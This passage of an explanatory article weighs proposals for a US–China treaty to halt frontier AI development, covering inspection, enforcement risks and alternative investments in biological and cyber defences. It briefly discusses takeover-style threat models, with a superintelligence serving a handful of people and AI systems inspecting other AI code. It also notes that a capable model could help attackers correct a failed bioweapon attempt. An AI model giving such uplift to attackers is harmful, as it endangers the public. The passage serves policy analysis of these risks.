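Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which the two countries might reach and carry out a full agreement. Joint declarations come in the first stage and secure communication channels in the second. Negotiations over training limits and chip inspections begin only in the third. The 2026 talks achieved parts of the first two stages.

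### Would either country accept the terms?

The United States would give up its chance to extend its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit. Under the draft, most chip sales between members would also be approved, so China could buy Nvidia's best chips for use in monitored data centres. The United States could still block sales of chipmaking machines, because those would need the council's consensus.

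China might object for the opposite reason. The treaty would stop Chinese developers from training their own frontier models but let existing models keep running. American companies would therefore go on using models better than any in China, with about seven times as much compute. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze unless it is more worried about the technology than about staying behind.

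Each would also have to trust the other's inspectors. American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models would have to show their training code to Chinese officials. The inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they saw. The draft allows less physical access to military and intelligence sites, although a government would probably choose such a site for a secret project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could one day inspect the code and report only whether it breaks the rules, but both countries would then have to trust that system.

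The benefits lost under a ban are harder to estimate. The draft makes exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, but it would stop the development of more capable general-purpose models. If such a ban had taken effect in 2025, AI would probably not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Scher and colleagues accept such losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thinks extinction is far less likely, or that mainly wants to keep hacking tools from criminals, would find the losses much too great.

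### Rule by two countries

Under MIRI's draft, a university in Brazil would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a medium-sized model. Brazil's government could recommend changes to the treaty, but the Executive Council could ignore them and amend the treaty without Brazil's consent. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips from members. The council could admit more countries only if both founders agreed.

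Many countries resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divided the world into nuclear powers and everyone else, and India refused to sign for that reason. An AI treaty would affect far more of the economy than the nuclear one. A government that had to keep track of AI researchers to enforce it could also use the same powers to repress critics at home.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is a much weaker reason for giving two governments such powers merely to keep existing hacking or biological capabilities from spreading.

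### Could enforcement start a war?

States have attacked nuclear facilities to stop proliferation. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Members of the MIRI agreement would promise not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression. A member under attack might well ignore that promise, and a country outside the treaty would not have made it. The council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

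Attackers can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Evidence of a secret AI project would often be weaker than evidence of a weapons factory, because a data centre full of AI chips may be used for something harmless. To reduce this danger, the draft requires the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop.

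Without a credible threat, though, a determined government could ignore the treaty. A bargain limited to non-proliferation avoids much of the risk of war, because the two powers would act against terrorists and weak states and would not have to threaten each other to enforce it. But Hendrycks and colleagues would combine this bargain with threats of sabotage between the great powers, which carry the same risk.

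### Building defences instead

Toner's alternative is to accept that capabilities will spread and use the time before they do to prepare. This wouldn't require foreign inspectors, and people could keep using new models. It works best where defenders can act quickly. For instance, browsers update themselves within days, so a company that finds a flaw before attackers do can protect most users.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers. They would limit its spread if attackers have the advantage and the damage could be catastrophic, as they believe is true of biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Power stations and waterworks are hard to defend because they often run old software that operators can't update without stopping the plant, and sometimes the company that made it no longer exists. Damage can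 also last a long time, since some large electrical transformers take years to replace.

Biology is harder still. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and a regulator first authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but by then countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Someone who designed a pathogen could release it in several cities at once.

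Some of these attacks have failed because the attackers lacked skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had sprayed anthrax in the city two years earlier, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody fell ill. A capable AI model could have helped the cult find the mistake.

Good respirators and cleaner indoor air would slow most airborne diseases, including new ones, and a country that invests in them benefits even if its rivals do nothing. Screening orders for synthetic DNA requires more cooperation, because an attacker whom one company turns away can try another abroad. But governments could send companies test orders to check whether they comply, which is much easier than finding every AI chip.
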